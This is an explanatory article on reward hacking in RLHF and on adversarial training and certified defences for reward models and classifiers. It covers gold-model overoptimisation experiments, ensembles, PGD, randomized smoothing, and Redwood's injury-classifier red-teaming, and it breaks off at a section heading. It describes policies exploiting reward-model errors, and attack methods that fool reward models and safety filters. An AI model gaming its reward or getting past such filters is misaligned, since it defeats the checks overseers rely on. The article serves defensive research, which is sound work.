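# Adversarial training and certified defences for reward models: what has been tried and why it has stayed small

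## Reward models, and why training against one resembles an attack

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how good people would judge the response to be. AI developers use reward models to train chatbots because having a person grade every response during training would cost too much. They first fit the reward model to a limited set of human judgements, then use it to grade the chatbot's responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the language model being trained is called the policy.

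The reward model makes mistakes, and during training the policy tends to drift toward whatever scores well, including bad responses that the reward model overrates. Researchers had earlier found a similar problem in image classifiers, where tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it. They developed two main defences. Adversarial training trains the model on inputs that fool it. A certified defence provides a proof that no change within a stated distance can alter the model's answer. Several groups have since tried to apply both to reward models.

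### Learning a score from pairs

Annotators usually read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Each such choice gives a preference pair, with one chosen and one rejected response. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as it can, by minimising this loss over all pairs:

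loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model scores the chosen response 1.5 and the rejected one 0.5, the gap is 1, the sigmoid of 1 is 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is 1.31, and training makes a large update towards reversing them. With a gap of 3 in the right direction, the loss is only 0.05, so the pair barely changes the model.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores in a pair, so adding 10 to every score for a given prompt changes nothing. More importantly, the loss covers only the responses in the training pairs. How the model scores anything else depends on how it generalises, which can vary a lot between models that look equally good. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, differing only in their random seeds. The 3-billion-parameter models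 all had close to 71% accuracy on held-out summary pairs, with a standard deviation under one percentage point. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time.

### What a policy update does with a wrong score

RLHF trains the policy to maximise

E[r(prompt, response)] − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The first term is the average score. The second is the KL penalty, which penalises the policy for moving away from the model it started as. KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy's probabilities have shifted, in units called nats, and β sets the penalty's weight. If a response scores 2.0 and the policy now produces it with e^5 (about 148) times its original probability, then at β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.5 and leaves 1.5.

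In one widely used family of algorithms, the policy generates several responses to one prompt at the start of each update. The reward model scores them, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score to get that response's advantage. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the sign of the advantage matters most here, since a flipped sign makes the update reinforce a response that it should suppress.

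One scoring error can change how training treats the other responses. In an invented example, four responses deserve scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.0. Their average is 0.3, so training should make the second and third more likely. But the reward model wrongly gives the last one 2.0, which raises the average to 0.8. The worst response now has an advantage of +1.2 and the other three have negative advantages, so three of the four signs are wrong. In the next round, the policy writes more responses like the worst one, and the reward model again scores them highly.

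Reward hacking occurs when the policy's score keeps rising while the true quality of its responses stalls or falls. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda, reproduces an early case from Atari games. The experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent against it from scratch. The score from the reward model climbed while the actual game score plummeted.

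*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a stand-in reward unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. It proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that choose at random with fixed probabilities), two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant. A constant reward is useless for training, so any workable guarantee has to be narrower, for example by covering only a restricted set of policies.

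### Adversarial examples, from pictures to scores

An adversarial example for an image classifier is a picture that someone has altered to make the classifier mislabel it. For example, shifting each pixel in a photograph of a cat by an amount no viewer would notice can make the classifier label it "dog". The threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the classifier. It might allow changes to any pixel by at most 3% of its range, with full access to the network's weights. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that fool the classifier under a given threat model, so it means little unless that threat model is reported too. The standard attack on images, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the gradient toward higher error while staying within the permitted distance. Randomized smoothing, a well-known certified defence,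 takes the classifier's majority answer over many noisy copies of the input.

The distance limit also means that the right answer is known without checking, because a picture of a cat that has barely changed still shows a cat. This doesn't hold for text, where changing one word can make a correct answer false and a complete rewrite can be as good as the original. An adversarial example for a reward model is a poor response that scores higher than a better one, so anyone who claims to have found one needs grounds independent of the reward model for calling the response poor.

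In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) judge one attack by annotators' preferences. The attacker edits the characters, words or tokens of the rejected response in a preference pair, and succeeds if the edited text outscores the chosen response. It tries 256 candidates at each step for up to 512 steps, for a maximum of about 131,000 candidates per response. They found that smaller searches make reward models look more robust than they are. They also test an attack that inserts an unrelated sentence into a good response, and count any increase in score as a success.

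Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, let the attacker write any response it can. An attack succeeds when the reward model under attack and a trusted judge rank a pair of responses in opposite orders. The judge may be a person, a strong language model or a larger reward model. Two similar responses can meet this test by chance, so in synthetic experiments Bukharin and colleagues also require the response to score above average on the model under attack and more than 1.96 standard deviations below average on the judge. Both averages are taken over ordinary responses from the starting model. A success rate under this stricter rule measures different events from one based on edited rejected responses, so comparing the two rates is not a valid way to rank two reward models.

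### The gold-reward-model experiment

Reward hacking is hard to measure because it requires knowing the true quality of the responses, and human labels are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as the true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They held out a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded the gold score throughout.

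They applied the pressure through reinforcement learning with the KL penalty switched off, and through best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. Best-of-n changes no weights, but it shifts the distribution of final responses by a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000.

In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The paper's appendix includes an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, the top answer was a description of a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, and at n = 30,000 the top answer was about potholes and had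 a gold score of 0.55. The rise and fall is clear only in averages over many prompts.

Gao and colleagues fitted that curve with two formulas. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance and R for the gain in gold score,

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants (this β has nothing to do with the price of KL above). Roughly, α describes the early gains and β the damage that builds up later. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-n peak at d = α/2β, and all the gain is gone at d = α/β, which is four times the peak's KL. For reinforcement learning the peak sits at log d = α/β − 1, and the gain runs out at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. The best-of-n formula passed a fair test: the researchers chose it using data up to n = 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula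 cannot be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, and they say so.

The constants changed smoothly with the proxy's size, and larger proxies were more robust to optimisation. More preference data also helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat chance. The policy's size mattered less than one might expect, though only two sizes were compared. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

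The design became the standard test, and later groups mostly used it with newer models. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 1.3 billion. Bukharin and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion and proxies of 8 billion. The gold model never captures everything people want, so a defence that passes has been tested only against one model's preferences. Gao and colleagues list the gap between labels and human intent as their main limitation.

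### The defences in ordinary use

The usual first defence is a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to the text the reward model learned from but does not correct the reward model's errors. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score at a given KL did not improve. The penalty only made the run settle earlier, much like early stopping, where training is halted before quality starts to fall. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Early stopping is also difficult outside the laboratory, where there is no gold score to track, human checks are costly, and a slight decline is easy to miss.

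How much drift to allow depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves, for an idealised setting with normally distributed rewards, that the achievable gain grows like the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The budget should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises the square root of that logarithm by only about 40%. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, the predicted form fitted well (R² of 0.97 to 0.99 without label noise), though for the smallest proxies a plain logarithm did about as well. Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses that approximates RLHF, but did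 not train a policy.

Ensemble methods target the errors directly by training several reward models and distrusting a response when they disagree. Coste and colleagues trained five proxy reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four models score a bad response near 1 (1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 1.1) and the fifth gives it 4.0. The mean is 1.64, so the outlier still raises the policy's reward. The minimum is 0.9, and the mean minus half the variance is 0.94.

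Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels in some runs to imitate disagreement among annotators. Under best-of-n sampling, the conservative rules (the minimum and the variance rule) showed no reward hacking with or without flipped labels, while the plain mean showed it when labels were flipped. The conservative rules raised the final gold score up to about 30% above that of the average single reward model with clean labels, and up to about 75% above it with noisy ones. Under reinforcement learning, the ensemble alone reduced reward hacking but did not end it. Adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without visibly reducing performance, whereas a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 and lost a good deal of performance.

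Eisenstein and colleagues reached a more sober verdict using human preference data. They compared ensembles whose five members shared one pretrained model with ensembles whose members each had their own pretraining run. Separate pretraining helped. In best-of-n selection of summaries with 3-billion-parameter reward models, responses chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, against 87.3% for the shared-pretraining ensemble and 85.3% for an average single model. But five habits got through even the more diverse ensembles:

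- The share of assistant answers in list format rose to roughly half, against about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a summary copied from its source also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
- Those same summaries dropped their numbers.

The ensemble failed because all its members scored these changes as improvements. If all five models give a bad response 4.0, the mean and minimum are both 4.0 and the variance is zero. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty reasonably well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that far from the training data all the members can extrapolate wrongly in the same direction. This probably also explains much of the difference between the two studies. Randomly flipped labels produce errors on which members disagree, and ensembles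 are good at removing those, but not at removing a habit that all the members picked up from the same human data.

Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for training and scoring, most of all when each member is pretrained separately. Later work has mostly tried to reduce that compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three scoring heads on one shared network, and *UMM-RM* (2025) lists other methods that average the weights of several reward models or train small add-ons to a common base. Sharing more of the network saves compute, but it would also seem to make shared errors more likely.

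### How far the policy is an attacker

Eisenstein and colleagues call the relation between policy and reward model "semi-adversarial", and Tamber and colleagues describe the policy as an adaptive adversary. Both descriptions are reasonable. Training searches for responses that score highly, whether they are excellent or overrated. If developers repair one weakness and resume training, the policy moves toward whatever the repaired model still overrates. A defence that only blocks a fixed list of tricks should therefore fail, as it does against a human attacker, who can switch to other tricks.

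Gao and colleagues distinguished between a policy actively manipulating its reward model and optimisation merely pushing responses outside the region where the reward model is reliable. They attributed most of the fall in gold score to the second, and thought their 2022 models were too weak for the first. They warned that their curves might stop holding once models became capable of such manipulation.

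The policy also works under tighter limits than the usual attacker. It learns from scores alone, while PGD needs the reward model's gradients. The KL penalty keeps it near its starting point. It begins as a fluent language model and has to produce whole responses, so it is not free to give the reward model an arbitrary string, a difference that *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* pointed out in 2018. Because training maximises the average score, the policy gains far more from an error it can exploit on thousands of prompts than from one that occurs on a single odd prompt.

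These limits make the policy a weaker attacker than PGD in some ways, but they also push it towards fluent text that is far from the original. Image defences protect the close neighbourhood of a known input, and a guarantee about small edits does not cover a summary that has doubled in length or an answer recast as a list.

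## The two defences in image classification, and how far they got

In both defences, the threat model limits how far the attacker may move a picture from the original. Under the ℓ∞ distance, the attacker may change every pixel value but none by more than a limit ε. Under the ℓ2 distance, the limit applies to the square root of the summed squared changes, so the attacker can concentrate the whole change in a few pixels. Most published results come from two collections of labelled photographs: CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger pictures in a thousand classes.

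### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small over pictures x with labels y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside that average:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a change to the picture, and S is the set of permitted changes. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is the training. A network that brought this quantity close to zero would resist nearly every permitted change on typical pictures, because even the worst change would leave its loss small. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network.

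Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD, which repeats one step several times:

x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(∇L) )

The gradient ∇L, taken with respect to the picture, gives the direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so each value moves by the same amount α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the permitted range to the nearest edge. Suppose a pixel value was 120 in the original and ε is 8, so the permitted range is 112 to 128. If the attack starts at 125 with α = 2 and the gradient stays positive, two steps take the value to 127 and then 129, and the projection returns it to 128.

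The training loop runs in this order:

1. Take a batch of labelled pictures.
2. Add a random permitted change to each one.
3. Run several PGD steps against the network's current weights.
4. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, using the original labels.
5. Update the weights to reduce that loss, then move to the next batch.

Step 5 treats the altered pictures as ordinary training data. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this when the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, in which the loss on the altered pictures fell steadily during training.

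They also checked whether PGD was missing much worse changes. For several pictures they restarted the attack from 100,000 random points, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network which resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients. When ε was large, networks trained against attacks that take a single gradient step overfitted to the narrow range of changes those attacks produce, and PGD still broke them. Small networks trained against PGD ended up giving every picture the same label, even though they could learn the task without an attacker.

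On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8 (on the 0–255 scale of pixel values) and seven PGD steps of size 2, their wide network got 87.3% of unaltered pictures right and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. With ordinary training it got 95.2% of unaltered pictures right, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. Results were much better on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with accuracy of 98.8% on clean pictures, 93.2% under a 40-step attack, and 89.3% under an attack with 100 steps and 20 restarts. As with the text attacks on reward models, a smaller search would have made the network look more robust than it was.

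Most of the extra compute goes into step 3. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) puts the compute for a training step with a 10-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step. A rough count gives a similar ratio. If a forward pass through the network takes one unit of compute, gradients for the activations take about one more and gradients for the weights another, so an ordinary training step takes about three. An attack step can skip the weight gradients, so it takes about two. Ten attack steps take 20, and the method in that study then trains on both the clean and the attacked copy of each picture, which adds six. The total is about 26 units, a little under nine times the three units for an ordinary step.

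### Defences that only seemed to work

When PGD fails to fool a network, the network may be robust, or the gradients PGD followed may have been useless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named the second case obfuscated gradients. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways a defence can cause it. Some defences include an operation with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others add randomness, so the gradient differs from run to run. A third group feeds the network's output back in as input many times, which makes gradients vanish or explode. In all three cases, adversarial examples still exist, but PGD fails to find them. Athalye and colleagues built an attack technique for each type and defeated seven of the nine defences they tested, all of which had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning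 conference.

Researchers responded by testing defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed around the particular defence. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tested them this way. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that this kind of test cannot be automated.

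An attack can only show that a network is weaker than people thought, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robust accuracy. Overestimates still appear on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, which tests each entry with a fixed set of four attacks called AutoAttack and records a lower figure if someone finds a stronger attack. In 2024, AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of networks using MeanSparse, an add-on that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal features. MeanSparse appeared to raise the CIFAR-10 record at ε = 8/255 from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack that uses a smooth approximation of the add-on when computing gradients reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below the same network without it. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, MeanSparse scored 44.78% under AutoAttack and 42.25% under the adapted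 attack, compared with 42.66% for the underlying network.

### Randomized smoothing

A certificate avoids this problem because it does not depend on how hard anyone has tried to attack. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier from any existing one. The smoothed classifier returns the original's majority answer over many copies of the picture, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value. The noise is much larger than the adversarial changes it protects against, so it tends to mask them.

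Suppose the original classifier gives the winning answer on noisy copies with probability at least p, where p is above one half. In its two-class form, the theorem guarantees that no change with an ℓ2 length below R can alter the smoothed answer, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. For pixel values from 0 to 1, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A change of length 1.0 could turn one pixel value from black to white, or shift a thousand values by 8 out of 255 each.

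The proof asks how many votes the winning answer could lose when an attacker shifts the picture by δ. Shifting the picture shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Among all classifiers that give the winning answer with probability p before the shift, the worst one has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its vote share drops to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖ / σ )

and the answer is safe while that stays above one half. In the example, a shift of length 1.0 leaves at least 63% of the vote, while a shift of 1.2 could leave only 47%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight, meaning that nobody can certify a larger ℓ2 radius from the vote shares alone. Because the proof assumes nothing about the original classifier, it covers networks of any size or design.

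With more than two classes, a more general formula can give a larger radius:

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The multi-class certificate in randomized smoothing uses a lower bound p_A on the top class's probability and an upper bound p_B on the runner-up's. If these bounds are 60% and 10%, the certified radius at noise level σ = 0.5 is 0.38. The two-class form gives 0.13, because it assigns the remaining 40% to a single rival class. Cohen and colleagues still used the two-class form in their experiments, because it requires only one estimate.

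Nobody can calculate exactly the probability p that a neural network assigns a noisy copy of an image to the winning class, so certification has to estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues first classified 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. They then classified 100,000 new copies and used the share assigned to that class to compute a lower confidence bound on p that would be wrong at most 0.1% of the time. If the bound was above one half, they reported the class and its certified radius. Otherwise they abstained.

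The number of samples also caps the radius. Even if all n copies give the same answer, the lower bound on p reaches only 0.001^(1/n). With 1,000 copies that is 0.993, for a radius of at most about 2.5σ. With 100,000 copies the cap is about 3.8σ, so using a hundred times as many copies raises it by only about half. On one graphics card, certifying a picture took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet, while classifying an ImageNet picture without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The network is trained on noisy pictures, because one trained on clean pictures may misclassify noisy copies, but training requires no attacks. Smoothing therefore takes less compute to train than adversarial training, but certifying its answers takes a lot, whereas an adversarially trained network takes no more compute to use than an ordinary one.

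*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tries to avoid the sampling by calculating how the noise passes through a locally linearised version of the network, and claims to certify nearly ten times faster. On CIFAR-10 it claims 86.1% certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, compared with 69.8% for an earlier method, and 81.0% compared with 29.2% at a radius of 3.0. (The ℓ1 distance adds up the absolute changes, so an ℓ1 guarantee is weaker than an ℓ2 guarantee of the same radius.) These very large gains depend on how well the linear approximation matches the real network, so they need independent checking before anyone treats them as the state of the art.

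A valid certificate can also guarantee less than its user expects. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the "Shadow Attack" of Ghiasi and colleagues, which changes a picture by more than the certified distance without a viewer noticing. The altered picture gets the wrong label, along with a certificate for it. The theorem remains true, since it guarantees only that nearby pictures get the same label, not that the label is correct. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) states the general objection in its title.

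### Interval bound propagation

The other main family of certified defences works through the network layer by layer, and interval bound propagation is the simplest example. It replaces each pixel value with the interval of values the attacker could give it, then computes the lowest and highest value each neuron in the next layer could take, and so on to the output. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the prediction. This guarantee is certain, while one from smoothing has a small chance of error.

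The intervals become too wide with depth because the method tracks each neuron's range separately and ignores how the neurons' values are related. Suppose two inputs x and y each lie between −1 and 1, and a layer computes their sum and their difference. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer again takes the sum and the difference, the true results are 2x and 2y, which also lie between −2 and 2. Interval arithmetic gives −4 to 4 because it allows x + y and x − y to both equal 2 at once, which is impossible. After ten such layers, the true range is −32 to 32, but the computed range is −1,024 to 1,024. With bounds that wide, the intervals for different classes overlap and the method cannot certify any predictions.

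Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, avoided this problem by training the network on the bounds themselves, so that it adapts until its intervals are tight. They reported what was then the best verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and two digit datasets, and also verified a model on a shrunken version of ImageNet. But such training restricts what the network can compute. A year later, Cohen and colleagues reviewed the field and found that no layer-by-layer method had worked on full-size ImageNet, where smoothing did work.

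### How well they work now

The table compares leading adversarially trained networks with the smoothed classifiers that Cohen and colleagues built in 2019. In the two CIFAR rows, "robust accuracy" is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack recorded against it. In the first ImageNet row, it is the share classified correctly under AutoAttack alone. In the last four rows, it is the share for which the classifier's answer is both correct and certified.

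| Dataset | Permitted change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | RobustBench |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | RobustBench |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.5 | 67% | 49% certified | Cohen and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | 57% | 37% certified | Cohen and colleagues |
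| ImageNet | ℓ2, 2.0 | 57% | 19% certified | Cohen and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 3.0 | 44% | 12% certified | Cohen and colleagues |

The first two rows come from the leaderboard as of April 2026. The third comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared 186 RobustBench models with undefended ones. The network in the third row also uses MeanSparse, so an adapted attack might lower its figure, as it did on the two CIFAR datasets. The certified figures cover a sample of 500 images, and later smoothing methods have improved on them.

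Robust networks are still considerably less accurate on clean pictures than undefended ones. Bunzel found that they were worse by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet, where an undefended network with the same architecture was available for comparison. The best undefended models of any design reach 99.5% and 91.0% respectively. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so progress there seems to have slowed or moved elsewhere.

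The certified rows cover much smaller changes than the ImageNet row above them. A 224 by 224 ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values, and changing each by 4/255 gives a total change with an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. The smoothed classifiers' certified accuracy had already dropped to 12% at a radius of 3.0. Those classifiers were also ordinary ResNet-50 networks from 2019, so some of the difference in accuracy reflects general progress in image classification. But the 12% holds against any attack within the radius, including future ones.

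### Why more compute was not enough

In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues tried to explain why CIFAR-10, a small and well-studied dataset, was still unsolved after years of adversarial training. They trained networks of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures and fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

loss = A / N^a + B / D^b + E

N is the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures, and E the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. The other letters are fitted constants, and both B and E depend on how realistic the synthetic pictures are. According to the fit, the previous record-holding network was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. The researchers then used the same compute to train a network less than a third of its size on more pictures, and gained about one point. With more compute, they reached 73.71%, which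 still led the leaderboard in April 2026.

The same formulas predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Matching human performance would take an estimated 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end graphics processors. Any extrapolation this long is uncertain, but three versions of the formula led to similar conclusions.

Of the 10,000 attacked pictures, 2,629 fooled the research team's best network. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 tried to label these, and 727 were classed as invalid because the labelled object was no longer recognisable or the picture now seemed to show something else. If people labelled correctly every picture that the network did, the average human score on the full set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Three people from one laboratory are a small sample, but the study suggests that even the standard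 limit of 8/255 lets an attacker make the original label invalid for about 7% of the test pictures. With those pictures removed, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%.

### What made images suitable

Both defences relied on properties of image classification that text and reward models share only in part:

- Pixel values are close to continuous. PGD can move a picture slightly in any direction, and smoothing can add Gaussian noise to it.
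- A small enough distance nearly always keeps the label fixed. The 727 invalid pictures are exceptions, but they are a minority even among the pictures that fooled the network.
- The labels already exist, so adversarial training can create millions of new examples without asking anyone to judge them.
- Gradients are cheap. One backward pass shows how to change every pixel value at once, and the CIFAR-10 networks in the scaling study had at most a few hundred million parameters, so ten extra passes per training step were affordable.

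## Adversarial training of language classifiers, and what model size adds

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its final layer, which predicts the next token, with one that outputs a score. A text classifier has nearly the same design but outputs a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", so hardened text classifiers are the closest precedent for hardened reward models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, paid people to fool one small classifier, then trained it on the examples they found. FAR AI, another safety organisation, ran automated attacks on classifiers of many sizes to see whether larger ones resist them better.

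### The injury filter

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system that reads three sentences of a story and adds a fourth, which should not introduce an injury. A 2.7-billion-parameter language model trained on fan fiction proposed a sentence, and a 304-million-parameter classifier estimated the probability that it introduced an injury. If the estimate exceeded a strict threshold, the system discarded the sentence and drew another. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted. The choice of injuries was arbitrary, but the team wanted a task simple enough for small models and untrained labellers so that they could push the failure rate very low.

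They trained a baseline classifier on about 166,000 labelled snippets, of which 10% contained an injury. They then collected adversarial examples from three sources:

- Contractors wrote stories that they considered injurious but that the classifier scored below 5%. Partway through, the team replaced the classifier with one trained on the examples so far. This source supplied 1,492 training examples.
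- GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' stories, and the team kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier failed to reject.
- Contractors edited injurious snippets using a rewriting tool, which supplied another 4,904. The tool highlighted the words that mattered most to the classifier. Clicking on a word brought up plausible replacements, ranked by how much each would lower the score.

The rewriting tool is a rough text equivalent of PGD, with a person checking at each step that the injury is still there. Human checks were necessary because labellers found an injury in only 46% of the stories contractors wrote from scratch, 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites and 21% of the paraphrases. An attack on images can reuse the original label, but here a person had to judge every new example.

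Ziegler and colleagues also tried to automate the attacker by training a language model to write snippets on which two classifiers, trained on somewhat different data, strongly disagreed. They wanted descriptions of injuries that one classifier had missed, but the model often produced harmless text that one had wrongly flagged. Its output also became repetitive, and they abandoned the approach. Bukharin and colleagues later had more success with an attacker that exploits disagreement between reward models.

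### Twice as long to find a failure

For the final evaluation, the team trained a series of classifiers, adding one source of adversarial examples at a time. They then paid contractors to break each one and recorded how long it took. The table compares the baseline with the classifier trained on all three sources.

| Measure | Baseline | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
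| Time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in a random sample containing 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimated share of filtered completions with an injury | 0.0030% | 0.0022% |
| Harmless completions rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the work of finding a failure, with or without the tool. Without the tool, the work increased 2.2-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5). The final classifier also caught many of the examples written against earlier ones. Examples written against the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, so most of its remaining weaknesses were old ones rather than side effects of the training.

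On ordinary stories, adversarial training made no measurable difference. The confidence intervals for the two filtered failure rates both start at zero and overlap almost completely. Without a filter, about 2.4% of completions contained an injury, so the baseline had already removed nearly all of them. It could do this because the rejection threshold was very low. The final classifier rejected any sentence it rated as having more than a 0.18% chance of injury. The system could discard about a third of all proposals with almost no loss in story quality, since another proposal was always available.

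Redwood's first announcement presented these results as a success. In September 2022 Ziegler, posting as dmz, wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the announcement's tone had been too positive. A colleague had used the rewriting tool to find a blatant failure in about 40 minutes. The completion began "His eyes exploded, and he died instantly", and the classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. An informal trial had suggested that the tool made contractors ten times as fast, but later experiments found that it made them only about twice as fast.

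A follow-up check raised doubts about whether the classifier had learned much from the adversarial examples. Even with the threshold raised to 50%, it passed more than 99% of the held-out tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although labellers had found injuries in most of them. dmz suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognising signs of the contractors' writing and flagging such text more readily. The contractors had repeated simple tactics, and the team had updated the classifier only once while using the final tool. More frequent retraining might have blocked those tactics early and forced the contractors to find others. The instructions had also rewarded the lowest possible score, which encouraged borderline injuries, so the training data contained few blatant ones.

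dmz did not regard this as evidence that adversarial training cannot work, because the project had made too many avoidable mistakes. The classifier was also small. Ziegler and colleagues expected a larger one to do considerably better but to leave them in much the same position, since even the best models of the time failed to understand many things that people do.

### Size alone

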